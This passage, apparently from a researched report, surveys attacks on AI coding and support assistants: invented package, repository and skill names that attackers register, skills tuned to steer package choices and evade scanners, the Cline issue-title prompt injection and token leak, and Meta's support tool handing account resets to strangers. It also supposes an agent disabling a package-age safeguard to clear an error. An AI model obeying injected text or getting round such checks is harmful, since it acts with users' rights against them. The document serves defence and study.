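That is about 330 answers in a million. If only 1 in 25 of the registered packages is malicious, about 13 answers in a million point to malware.

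The estimate assumes that registered names come up as often as other invented names. An attacker would choose the names that models repeat most, which would raise the figure. The estimate also assumes one invented name per answer, and a developer who asks after the names are registered, runs every command and checks nothing. Any checking would lower the figure. The 1 in 25 share is the least certain number, because it rests on one known case and 22 packages that nobody has examined. The estimate is useful mainly for scale. Any single answer poses a tiny risk to a developer, but an attacker can wait for millions of answers.

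### An invented name that spread by copying

The estimate treats each answer as a new guess, but people also copy wrong names from one project to another. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces one npm package name through 237 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody had ever published a package under that name, which sounds like a blend of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript programs, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

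Eriksen traced the non-existent package to an update to a public repository on October 17, 2025. The update added 47 AI-written skill files, which are sets of instructions that agents load and follow, and at least two contained a command to run the package. About a hundred copies of the repository kept one of these files in the same place, one user put it into more than 30 other repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. Apparently nobody tried the command, or nobody who tried it fixed the file.

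On January 14, 2026, Eriksen claimed the name and published an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because automated scanners and mirrors fetch everything. Downloads usually fall to zero after that, but this package had between one and four a day over the next five days. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skill files. That is plausible, though download counts don't identify the downloader, and a few curious people could produce the same numbers. No one was harmed, but a model has to invent a name only once to create this risk, and the people who later run the command may never have used that model.

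### Repositories and skills

Models also guess the names of things other than packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) applies the idea to code repositories and add-ons for personal assistants, and calls the attack HalluSquatting.

A GitHub address consists of an owner and a project name, and different owners can use the same project name. Developers tend to remember the project and forget the owner, so when they tell an assistant to clone (download a copy of) a project, the assistant has to supply the owner. Spira and colleagues asked six models 100 times each for the command to clone each of 15 projects. The models gave a wrong address 0.9% of the time for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten projects from 2025 that were popular at the time of the study. The researchers attribute the difference to training data, because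 most of the new projects appeared after the models' training ended. New and popular projects are the best targets for attackers, because many people ask for them and models usually get the owner wrong.

Most of the wrong addresses were not directly useful to an attacker. Often the owner was a real but unrelated account, so the command would fail or fetch somebody else's code. In 27% of the queries about new projects, though, the owner didn't exist, so an attacker could have registered that name. The models often repeated the project's name as the owner's, which an attacker can predict without querying a model. The guesses were also fairly consistent. In 26 of the 60 pairings of model and project, a single address made up more than half of the answers.

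The researchers then tested the full attack on six coding assistants, using one popular project. They registered the address that models most often invented and tried each setup 20 times. The assistants fetched the wrong repository in 35% to 100% of attempts, depending on the assistant. Some then ran a planted script or followed planted instructions, so the full attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of attempts.

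For add-ons, the researchers used ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, they asked for 14 skills by name, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, the assistant tried to use an identifier that nobody had registered. One cause is that a skill's title and its identifier can differ. The skill listed as "Google Calendar", for example, has the identifier gcalcli-calendar, so asking for it by title doesn't give the assistant the right identifier. The assistant also drops words from names. ClawHub's installation instructions repeat "skill" so often that the model tends to treat it as filler, even when it is part of the name.

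The paper's abstract gives rates of "up to 85%" for repositories and "up to 100%" for skills. The 100% applies to individual skills for which all ten attempts went wrong. That happened for 10 of the 14 skills, but the researchers chose skills whose names looked likely to cause trouble, so the figure is weak evidence about the marketplace as a whole. The paper doesn't tie the 85% to a particular experiment, and its results include both higher and lower figures. Models without an assistant around them had a 100% error rate on most of the new projects, while the highest success rate for a complete attack on a coding assistant was 65%.

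The test registrations were harmless. On GitHub, the researchers copied the real project into the repository they had registered, made the repository private between experiments and deleted it at the end. The skills they published worked like the originals, so anyone who installed one by accident got what they wanted. Because the researchers added the malicious parts only on their own machines, the experiments did not test whether GitHub's or ClawHub's malware scanning would have stopped a real attacker. ClawHub replied that its scans and reviews block malicious releases, but the researchers cite other work that found such scans easy to evade.

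Several companies declined to treat the reported problem as a security flaw in their own products. GitHub said that it intends for people to be able to create repositories under unclaimed names. Anthropic and xAI said that a model's mistakes fall outside their bug bounty programmes. OpenClaw said that a person who installs a skill has chosen to trust it. ClawHub and Cline, the maker of one of the assistants, said they would consider changes. Each answer is defensible, but together they leave nobody responsible for checking that the name was right.

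### Searching first

The simplest remedy is to have the assistant search the web before it downloads anything. Spira and colleagues sent 1,500 clone requests to Cursor CLI, a command-line coding assistant, and 1,381 of them produced a usable address. When the assistant searched the web first, 93.4% of the addresses were right. When it didn't, 4 of 442 (0.9%) were right.

Whether the assistant searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. For one project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to clone it, and got the address wrong every time. When asked what the cloning command was, it always searched and was always right. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 94% of the runs that told it to clone the project, but in only 10% of those that asked it to print a command. Because developers can't be expected to know this, the researchers recommend that the software around the model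 enforce a search before any download.

A much smaller test of packages points the same way. In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park gave coding agents the ten tasks on which models alone had invented the most package names. The agents, which used models from the first half of 2025, invented roughly half as many. Cursor, with extra tools for looking up documentation and searching the web, invented fewer still, but it occasionally made one up. Park ran the tests by hand, and the results from ten deliberately difficult tasks are weak evidence of how often this happens in normal work.

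Searching works as long as nobody has registered the wrong name, but once an attacker has, it may find the attacker's version. In the ClawHub experiment, three of the skills had Chinese documentation. When the researchers searched for those skills by their English titles, the real ones did not appear in the top ten results. The researchers' own English-language copies came first, scoring two to three times higher than the runner-up.

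Looking a package up on PyPI has the same weakness. Hillah and colleagues point out that a detector based on lookups misses an invented name once someone has registered it, because the lookup succeeds. A lookup can show that a name is unregistered, but it cannot confirm that a registered package is the right one.

### Allowing only names on a list

A model can also be prevented from writing a missing name in the first place. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, do this while the model is producing its answer. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score ℓ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

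P(token *v*) = exp(ℓ(*v*)) / Σ exp(ℓ(*u*)), summed over all tokens *u*

PackMonitor detects when the model writes "pip install". Until the end of that line, it sets the score of any token that can't lead to a name on an approved list to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability zero. If the list contained only numpy and numba, the model could follow "num" with "py" or "ba" but not with "eric", and it could end the name after "numpy" but not after "nump".

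The list in the experiments contained all 706,618 package names on PyPI. Without PackMonitor, the five models tested invented between 3.25% and 8.39% of the packages they recommended. With it, they invented none, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. Every other method Liu and colleagues tried left some invented packages. Putting valid package names into the prompt sometimes made things slightly worse. Fine-tuning (further training on clean examples) cut one model's rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but also cut its score on HumanEval, a standard coding test, from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left HumanEval scores unchanged, as expected, since those tasks ask for short functions and don't involve installing anything.

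The zero follows from PackMonitor's design, which lets the model write only package names that are on a list. If an attacker has registered a name on PyPI, it is on PyPI's list, so PackMonitor would allow it. Liu and colleagues suggest refreshing the list regularly to keep up with new packages, but that would also add new malicious ones. A company could instead use its own list of approved packages, which would bring the guarantee closer to what developers want. Even then, a model that was about to invent a name would have to write a real one instead, and that might not be the package the developer needs.

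The evidence is also narrow. The tests used small models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and covered install commands in chat answers. They did not cover agents or the files where projects usually list their required packages. Because the method changes scores inside the model, a developer who uses a hosted model would depend on the company that runs it to apply the method.

### Blocking names at the registry

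Registries can block names from being used, and already block some. PyPI prohibits certain names and treats some different spellings as the same name, but Churilov reports that 41 of the disclosed names were still open to registration. On npm, 12 of the 16 names that all five models invented were open, and the other four were in a scope that belongs to an organisation. npm also replaces some malicious packages with placeholders that nobody else can use, so the 13 npm names with a malware history are not available to new attackers.

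A registry could easily reserve the 104 shared names, but reserving every invented name would be hard. One sweep of five models produced 2,282 names, the 2025 paper found over 200,000, and new models will invent others. A registry that reserved all plausible names would also stop honest developers from using them. Blocking therefore makes most sense for names that several models share, because an attacker can reach the most victims by registering one of them.

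For GitHub, Spira and colleagues suggest going further and preventing different owners from using the same repository name. That would stop the attack they tested, but it would also break a basic feature of the site, since developers constantly make their own copies of projects and usually keep the name. They also suggest that platforms register the most likely wrong names themselves and redirect them to the right project, which seems much less disruptive. ClawHub is considering something similar.

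### Waiting before installing

A newer defence, which doesn't depend on the package's name, is to refuse any version younger than a set age, in the hope that someone will have spotted a malicious release by then. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the package managers pnpm and Yarn introduced such a setting in September 2025, followed by Bun in October and npm in February 2026. Since version 11, pnpm has applied a 24-hour minimum by default. npm's setting is off until the user turns it on.

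For a package that has existed for years, the rule usually causes no trouble, because the package manager can install an older version. A newly squatted name has no older version, so the install fails. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a help page on blocked npm packages, shows the error pnpm gives in this case and the command that turns the rule off. An agent with terminal access could run that command if it treated the error as an obstacle to clear, so the setting is safer where the agent can't change it.

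Critics say that attackers can wait out a delay on installing new packages. Socket, a company that scans open-source packages, reports that view but argues that even an hour's or a day's delay can block most opportunistic attacks. The critics' point seems stronger for slopsquatting than for other attacks on packages. When attackers take over a popular package, thousands of people may install the bad version within hours, so someone is likely to notice quickly. A squatted name attracts few installs and can go unnoticed, while models keep suggesting it for as long as people use them, so an attacker loses little by letting the package age for a day or a week.

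The package managers pnpm and, since version 12, npm no longer run a package's scripts by default during installation, Socket reports. That removes the easiest way for an attacker's code to start. But the code can still run when the developer's program uses the package, and an agent that has just installed a package will often run the program next to see if it works.

A longer waiting period would catch more. Hillah and colleagues built a detector that flags a package for review if its first release is less than 180 days old and its author field is empty. It flagged two packages that had passed an ordinary lookup and that models had imported when prompts named them. The researchers don't accuse either project of anything, and both may be honest. The detector initially gives flagged packages a 30% chance of being a problem. The researchers chose that figure by judgement and intend it to change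 as people check the flags. One false alarm would lower it from 3/10 to 3/11, or about 27%. A chance that low justifies having a person look at the package, but not blocking it automatically. Honest new projects also have short histories and incomplete profiles, so a developer who refused every package under 180 days old would avoid many squatted names but would also miss most new software.

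## What else does a coding assistant take on trust from a project?

An invented package name comes from the model itself, but a coding assistant also acts on text that other people wrote. Suppose a developer downloads a project and asks an assistant to fix a failing test. Before changing any code, the assistant may read the bug report, the documentation, a file of project rules and some skills. It may also start helper programs listed in the project's configuration. The developer may not have looked at any of this.

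| What the assistant reads | Who can write it | Whose rights the assistant then uses |
|---|---|---|
| Issues (bug reports and requests) | On a public GitHub project, usually anyone with an account | The developer's, or those of the automated job that reads the issue |
| Documentation | The project's maintainers, or whoever runs the website | The developer's |
| Configuration files | The project's owner and anyone whose changes the project accepts | The developer's |
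| Rules files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The same people | The developer's |
| Skill files | Whoever published the skill, and anyone who edited the copy | The developer's, in every task that loads the skill |

The authors range from close colleagues to complete strangers, but the rights are nearly always the developer's own.

Issues and documentation pages are meant only to be read, so a model that obeys a command hidden in one has been prompt-injected. People write rules files and skills to steer the model, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would follow a malicious skill. Configuration files may take effect without involving the model at all. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, a post by the security company Mindgard, describes project files that can start a program or widen the assistant's permissions when a session opens.

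### An issue title and a software release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installs. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of its command-line program. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account. *Clinejection* gives the account of Adnan Khan, the security researcher who had found the underlying flaw, writing as adnanthekhan.

On December 21, 2025, Cline began using Claude to sort new issues on GitHub. Each issue started an automated session on a build server, which pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run shell commands. GitHub records who may change a project's code, but Cline had set up the session to accept issues from everyone. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, a title that told Claude to install a package worked every time, and the package's install script then ran Khan's code.

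The session couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a set of files saved to avoid downloading them again, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who ran code in the session could plant files in the cache, and the nightly job would later run them. That job held the tokens, or secret keys, for publishing Cline to npm and to two stores for editor extensions. The same tokens could also be used to publish ordinary releases.

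The full chain therefore looked like this:

1. The automated session accepted a title from anyone with a GitHub account.
2. Claude accepted the title's instructions and installed a package.
3. The nightly job accepted whatever files it found in the cache.
4. npm accepted a release because it came with a valid token.
5. Developers' machines accepted the release because it carried Cline's name.

Unlike a squatted package, this case fits the definition of a confused deputy exactly. The person who opened the issue had no right to run commands on Cline's build server, but Claude did, and the issue was a request to Claude.

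Khan reported the flaw on January 1, followed up three times without a substantive answer, and went public on February 9. Cline removed the issue-sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. On February 17, an unknown person used it to publish version 2.3.0. Its only change was an added command that installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the ClawHub experiments, on the user's machine.

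About eight hours later, Cline released a clean version and deprecated the compromised one. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, counts about 4,000 downloads by then, though some were probably automated, as with Eriksen's test package. Likhith works for StepSecurity, which sells monitoring of package releases and flagged the compromised one 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith reports that earlier releases had come from Cline's automated pipeline with a cryptographic statement of their origin. The compromised release came from a user account without such a statement, but npm still accepted it.

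The accounts disagree, or leave gaps, on three points:

- **How the token leaked.** Rizwan presents the issue-sorting flaw as the cause. Khan calls it the most obvious path but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Between January 31 and February 3, Khan saw failures in the nightly job that looked like signs of a tampered cache, possibly the work of Khan's own published tool. Rizwan mentions those signs only when thanking Khan. Steps 4 and 5 certainly happened, but neither account proves that an attacker went through steps 1 to 3.
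- **The warning.** On February 10, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline credentials, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. Rizwan admits the mistake with the token but leaves out this exchange. According to Khan, Cline later conceded that the warning had been right.
- **The harm.** Rizwan calls the added program benign and the impact low. Likhith calls OpenClaw a dangerous thing to install secretly, because it can run commands, has full disk access and keeps running in the background. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in older OpenClaw versions, but the command installed the latest one, so that flaw should not have mattered.

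Neither Rizwan nor Likhith reports that anyone misused the installed copies. The harm was low more because of the program the intruder chose than because of any safeguard, since the same token could have published malware.

Cline has since dropped the AI issue sorting, which Rizwan compares to giving every GitHub user a shell on the build server. Rizwan says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

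### Skills that influence the choice of package

Someone who wants an assistant to install a particular package can also write a skill and wait for people to use it. Skills spread through marketplaces, shared templates and copied repositories. In Eriksen's study, the file with the unpublished package name spread this way with no attacker involved. Two papers from May 2026, which share several authors, measured what a deliberately written skill can do.

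Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, tried to make models recommend one chosen Python package. They started from an ordinary skill. A program then used a language model to draft additions to it, tested them on practice questions and kept what worked best. The researchers measured success on separate questions from the 2025 package hallucination benchmark:

rate(*S*) = (1/|*Q*|) × Σ Pr[*p* ∈ Deps(*M*(*S*, *q*))], summed over all questions *q* in *Q*

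Here *M*(*S*, *q*) is the model's answer to question *q* with skill *S* loaded, Deps is the set of packages that the answer imports or installs, and *p* is the chosen package. The rate is the share of answers that import or install *p*. The questions were ordinary programming requests that never mentioned *p*.

| Model | Plain recommendation in the skill | Tuned skill | Tuned skill, Stack Overflow questions |
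|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 35.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 66.7% | 89.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61.3% | 93.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 87.5% | 100% | 62.1% |

The first two columns of results use questions that a language model wrote about popular packages. The largest Qwen model was the easiest to steer, even with a plain recommendation. That makes sense if larger models follow instructions better, because the attack depends on the model following the skill's instructions. Skills tuned on one model often worked on others.

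The rates should be discounted somewhat. The percentages in the first two columns imply test sets of only about 30 to 80 questions, and all five models are small, open and more than a year old. The researchers recorded only what the models wrote, not whether anyone installed the package. They also set the search to maximise success and put no weight on hiding the package's name. When they removed the name from the skill or heavily obscured it, the rate fell to zero. A skill of this kind therefore has to refer to its package in some recognisable form, which a careful reader could find.

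Most scanners still missed it. Liu and colleagues ran their skills through eight checks. Three scanners analysed a skill's text without running it; two found nothing and one reported a low risk. Of four scanners that use language models or agents, one flagged the skills. A sandbox, which runs each skill in isolation and monitors its behaviour, flagged all the skills. The researchers then revised one skill to address what the scanners had flagged. The language-model scanner that had caught it no longer did, and the sandbox lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The revised skill still got its package into 65.5% of answers from the 7B Qwen model, down from 89.7%.

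Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmless Yet Harmful*, tested skills that encouraged models in general terms to be imaginative and thorough, without promoting a chosen package. The skills made models invent more package names, which slopsquatters could then register. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers with an invented package rose from 3.5% to 57.8% on questions about long-popular packages. The effect varied a lot between models: on the same questions, the share rose from 5.2% to 12.3% with the smaller Qwen model and from 8.9% to 27.3% with Google's Gemma 3.

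The paper also tested a skill tuned on Qwen with one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025. The share of GPT-5's answers that contained an invented package rose from 1.3% to 29.3%. That share is one of the two factors in the earlier estimate of how often an answer leads to a registered package, so a skill like this would multiply the estimate by about 23 for people who load it. The attacker's job also gets easier because the invented names repeat more. With the larger Qwen model, the share of invented names that were distinct fell from 73.7% to 54.4%.

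In tests of the wording, encouragement to be creative accounted for most of the effect. On its own it raised the large Qwen model's rate to 44.6%, while encouragement to be exhaustive left it at 3.6%. A gentler version, written to avoid suspicion from people and scanners, raised the rate only to 8.3%, so there is a trade-off between strength and disguise here too.

Scanners had even less evidence to work with, since these skills name no package and ask for nothing harmful. One scanner rated the original, harmless skill high risk and the altered ones low risk. Only one of six scanners, which uses AI, flagged the altered skills as malicious. A version tuned to evade that scanner got past it and still led the large Qwen model to give invented names in 42.4% of its answers. Hsu and colleagues conclude that auditors should test how a skill changes a model's behaviour instead of only reading the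 skill, and suggest lists of approved packages. Such a list would also have blocked the package in the other study, whatever the skill recommended.

### One decision about a folder that keeps changing

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, the coding tool asks whether to trust it and loads the project's configuration only if the developer says yes. This is the main safeguard against a project's own files.

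Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, from May 2026, compared the trust prompts in four tools, drawing on research by the security company Adversa AI. Claude Code's prompt reads "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" An earlier version warned that the project could run code through MCP, and let the user trust the folder with MCP turned off. The prompt in Google's Gemini CLI lists the project's helper programs by name, so a careful reader has something to inspect. Cursor's prompt mentions MCP only in general terms, and the one in GitHub's Copilot CLI doesn't mention it. In all four, the default answer is to trust the folder.

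Developers often lack the information to judge whether to trust a project. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) points out that a project can cause code to run in many ways, and that a reviewer has to find all of them while an attacker needs only one. It also cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. A job applicant in that position has a reason to trust the project and little evidence that it is malicious.

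Even a correct decision to trust a project can go out of date. A developer may inspect a project in January, find nothing wrong and trust the folder. In July a new contractor changes the configuration, the developer downloads the latest version, and the tool loads the new file because the developer trusted the folder in January. Mindgard reported this behaviour in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI. The tools recorded the trusted folder's location but not its contents. Programmers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use" because something changes between when a program checks it and when the program uses it.

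The January answer also covers people who joined the project later and anyone who steals a contributor's account. Mindgard notes that the dialog doesn't mention this, so a user who means "I trust what is here now" has in effect agreed to every future change. More generally, approval prompts are an incomplete safeguard because they depend on a person having the time and information to judge what they approve.

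### What the makers replied

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all declined to treat Mindgard's February 2026 reports as security flaws. Anthropic said that trusting a workspace means trusting its contents as they change, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. It similarly told Adversa AI that accepting the dialog means consenting to everything the project ships. OpenAI said the user had already trusted the project and that asking again after every change could wear people out. Google described the behaviour as intended.

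The makers are right that a developer who downloads changed code and runs its tests already executes the new code with the same rights and without a dialog. But configuration can take effect as soon as the tool opens, before the developer has looked at anything, and a reviewer may not realise that a one-word change in it alters which program starts. Mindgard also responds convincingly to the worry that repeated questions would tire users. Configuration files rarely change once a project is running, so the tool would seldom need to ask about a change.

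Other companies' tools already ask users for confirmation. Cursor once tied approval of a project's MCP server to the server's name, not to the command that started it. Check Point Research reported this in 2025, and Cursor released a fix within 13 days. Microsoft's VS Code asks for confirmation when someone adds an MCP server to a project or changes its configuration. Mindgard recommends that every tool store a fingerprint of the files that can run code and show the user what changed before loading a new version.

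### What the makers changed in 2026

OpenAI has since done this for hooks, which are commands that the tool runs at set moments, such as the start of a session. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex ties trust to a hook's exact definition and skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Datadog Security Labs dates this to version 0.129.0, and a fuller review at startup to 0.131.0. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, describes an August release that asks before loading any configuration from an unfamiliar project, with "no" as the default. If the user declines, Codex still loads the user's own settings but ignores the project's configuration, hooks and rules, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The user's answer to the general question still applies to the folder's location.

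Gemini CLI used to trust folders automatically in unattended runs, such as jobs on a build server. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Novee Security's finding that an outsider with no rights could load malicious settings and run commands on the host machine. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Since Google's April fix, users must explicitly set up trust for such runs, and the advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), warns that existing jobs may break. For ordinary use, Google's *Trusted Folders* describes the prompt asking whether to trust a folder as off by default. Mindgard and Help Net Security both describe a dialog on first use, so the default may depend on the version.

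Anthropic closed several gaps one at a time. The March notes in *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) list a fix for a bug that silently enabled all of a project's MCP servers on the first run, and another that stopped skills from loading out of folders such as the one where npm stores downloaded packages. An August release, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.225*, added the trust question to a command that had lacked it. According to Anthropic's autumn release notes (2026), when a user adds a second folder to a session, Claude Code now waits for separate approval before it registers plugin sources from that folder. When the shell command sandbox is on, it also no longer loads skills from subfolders unless the user starts in or moves to them.

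Other changes reduce how many questions the tools ask the user. In June, Cursor (2026) added a mode to its command-line tool that runs pre-approved actions at once and puts others in a sandbox where it can. For the rest, a classifier decides whether to allow the action, try another approach or ask the user. Since November 9, add-ons that Claude writes for Claude Code have turned on without asking in two of Claude Code's modes. People may well read questions more carefully when there are fewer of them, and a sandbox limits the damage when an answer is wrong. A classifier can recognise a destructive command, but it usually has no more information than the developer about who wrote the file that led to it.

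## How did a support assistant let strangers into Instagram accounts?

Unlike a coding assistant, which works with its user's rights, a customer service agent uses some of the company's rights on behalf of people it can't see. Many requests, such as a question about opening hours, do little harm if the wrong person makes them, but a successful request to get back into an account gives that person everything in it. In spring 2026, an AI-assisted support tool at Meta, which owns Instagram, sent strangers password reset links for thousands of accounts.

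### What a recovery code proves

Someone who has forgotten a password can't log in, so a service needs another way to recognise them. Most services use a contact address that the owner gave earlier:

1. Ana opens an account and gives her email address. The service sends a message there, and she confirms that she received it.
2. Years later, someone asks to reset the password on Ana's account.
3. The service looks up the address in its records and sends a code or a link to it.
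4. Whoever receives the code enters it and chooses a new password.

Anyone can make the request in step 2, but however convincing they are, they can't finish step 4 unless they can read Ana's mail. The code proves only that a person controls the address it went to. The link between that address and the account comes from the service's own record, which Ana created in step 1.

If the service instead sends the code to an address the person has just supplied, entering it correctly shows only that the person can read mail sent to that address.

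The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a similar rule in its Digital Identity Guidelines (SP 800-63-4). A service may send a recovery code to an email address, phone number or postal address that it has already validated for that account. It must also notify the account holder of the recovery, so an owner who didn't request it finds out.

Even a sound recovery process has two weak points. A thief who breaks into Ana's mailbox can take over every account that sends codes there, and Ana can't recover those accounts if she loses access to the mailbox. Two-factor authentication (2FA) helps with the first problem by requiring a second proof at login, such as a code from an app on her phone, so a new password alone isn't enough.

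### The missing comparison

Meta previewed its AI support assistant in December 2025 and released it widely on Facebook and Instagram in March. At launch, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would answer questions and carry out tasks such as resetting passwords, typically responding in under five seconds. Help for people who couldn't log in started with selected cases in the US and Canada.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failure in High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. Users could ask the tool to email them a reset link. The system should have compared the address they gave with the one on the account and rejected the request if the two differed. Because of a bug in what the letter calls "a separate code path", it didn't, and it sent the link to the address given. Anyone who opened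 the link could set a new password and, if the owner hadn't turned on 2FA, log in.

This makes the tool a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Meta could have exposed the stranger by checking the address in its own records. The attack was even easier than finding out the name of Tymshare's billing file, because Instagram user names are public.

The attack also needed no hidden instructions. Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, remarks that it hardly counts as prompt injection, because the support system let a chatbot skip through the whole recovery process. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), describes the attack as persuasion and compares eager chatbots to human support staff whom fraudsters talk into opening accounts. Willison's description fits the evidence better, because the attackers made a request that an honest customer might also make, and nobody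 has reported that they needed to argue for it.

### How many accounts, and for how long

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give April 17 as the date of the breach and May 31 as the date Meta discovered it. They report that it affected 20,225 people, including 30 in Maine. That would average about 460 accounts a day over those 44 days, although the takeovers may have come in bursts.

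The misuse may have begun earlier than Meta's date. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, the month of the wide release. They could have discussed it without using it, so the report doesn't contradict Meta's date, but it suggests that outsiders knew about the flaw long before Meta did.

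In its letter to Nebraska, where it counted 37 people, Meta says these totals cover people who had a password reset through the tool, hadn't turned on 2FA, and had accounts that an unauthorized person had "likely" entered. Meta calls the count an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the resets. SecurityWeek reports the same qualification in the Maine letter, which covers the full total. Some press reports left it out. For example, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, gives the figure as "at least 20,225".

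Meta's uncertainty is understandable, because an owner who had lost access to an old email account and gave the tool a new address would have left much the same records as a thief who gave one. If Meta couldn't tell the two apart after investigating, the tool had little chance of doing so during the conversation.

*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports a larger number from internal Meta documents. According to the documents, the attack affected about 34,000 accounts, and hackers breached 20,000 of them. The article doesn't explain what happened to the other 14,000. Some may be accounts where a stranger reset the password but 2FA stopped the login, since Meta's public count leaves those out.

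Hackers changed the user names of more than 3,500 accounts, which suggests that some wanted names to sell. Short user names fetch high prices, and Krebs on Security reports that the people who publicised the method claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. Other hackers wanted an audience. The internal documents list the account of a senior US Space Force official, where hackers posted pro-Iran messages. Political messages also began to appear at the end of May on the old Obama White House account, unused since 2017, and most reports attribute them to the same flaw.

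Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on June 12, warns that an intruder may also have reached Facebook or Threads accounts connected to the Instagram one. When accounts are connected, one service relies on another's login, so Facebook and Threads may have accepted an Instagram login from someone whose ownership of the account was never checked.

### What the attackers' video showed

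On May 31, a video of the method spread on Telegram. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker first used a VPN to make their internet connection appear to come from near the victim's home. The attacker then asked for a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. The attacker typed the code into the chat, and a "Reset Password" prompt appeared, according to Straight Arrow News' *Obama's White House Instagram account among thousands exposed in hack*.

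The video and Meta's letter describe the same failure with different details:

| | Meta's letter | The attackers' video |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Send a reset link to this address | Link this new address to the account |
| What reached the stranger's mailbox | A reset link | A one-time code to type into the chat |
| Location | Not mentioned | VPN set to the victim's area |
| Accounts with 2FA | The stranger couldn't log in | The attack failed, the hackers said |

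The difference in the first row affects what would count as a repair. Meta promises in its letter that the system will compare an address with existing account information before starting any password reset. But if the assistant really did add the new address to the account, as the video suggests, a comparison made after that would find the stranger's address on file and allow the reset. The service would therefore need to require proof before adding an address as well as before sending a link. The letter may instead be a less precise description of the same steps, since a reset message can mention "linking" an address without the system saving it to the account.

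The exchange could look safe because of the code in the second row. As in a familiar security check, a secret was sent by email and typed back correctly. But the code had gone to the attacker's own mailbox, so typing it back proved that the attacker controlled that mailbox and did not show that they owned the account.

Location was the only obstacle in the video that depended on who the owner was. In its December post, quoted by Engadget, Meta said that its systems recognised users' usual devices and familiar locations "better than ever". How much a familiar location proves depends on how often an impostor can produce one:

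odds of being the owner after a match = odds before × P(match | owner) / P(match | impostor)

Suppose that 90% of owners ask for help from their usual area, and only 1% of impostors are there. A location match then makes the odds that the requester is the owner 90 times higher. If impostors start using VPNs and 90% of them match too, a match no longer changes the odds. Celebrities and companies are the easiest to imitate this way, because their home cities are often public.

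Meta's March announcement had described a different AI system that stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would have looked harmless alone. A VPN hides the new location, and a password reset is a normal part of account recovery.

Sources disagree about whether the method worked on accounts with 2FA. Engadget reports researchers' claims that it did. Meta says it didn't, and so do the hackers who published the video, according to Krebs on Security. The hackers had an incentive to exaggerate what their method could do, so their agreement with Meta makes the researchers' claim less likely. If any accounts with 2FA were taken over, Meta's count would miss them, because it includes only people without 2FA.

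### Switching it off and repairing it

Meta says that on the day it discovered the misuse, it turned off the tool, which took the faulty code out of use, and cancelled all the reset links that code had produced. It then put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint and told users to reset their passwords through verified channels.

On June 1, a Meta spokesperson said the issue had been resolved. The next day, more users reported losing access, and people in the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The reports aren't enough to tell whether it did. Some of those users may have lost their accounts before May 31 and noticed late, and Meta's checkpoint would also have locked people out until they verified themselves.

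"Resolved" seems to have meant that Meta had switched the tool off. In its June 5 letter, Meta said it would fix the bug before relaunching the tool. In its notice to users a week later, it said it had fixed the bug. Neither document gives a date for the tool's return. In the letter, Meta also promised to review similar recovery processes across its platforms.

The internal documents suggest that Meta's response was narrower than the letter might lead a reader to think. Isaac and Tan quote a decision to leave all products on and pause one experiment, a password-recovery chat on Instagram, while keeping the "other entrypoints" available. This can be consistent with the letter if the faulty path ran only in that experiment. The decision does mean that Meta judged the problem to be one missing check in one process, and kept its other support agents running while it reviewed them.

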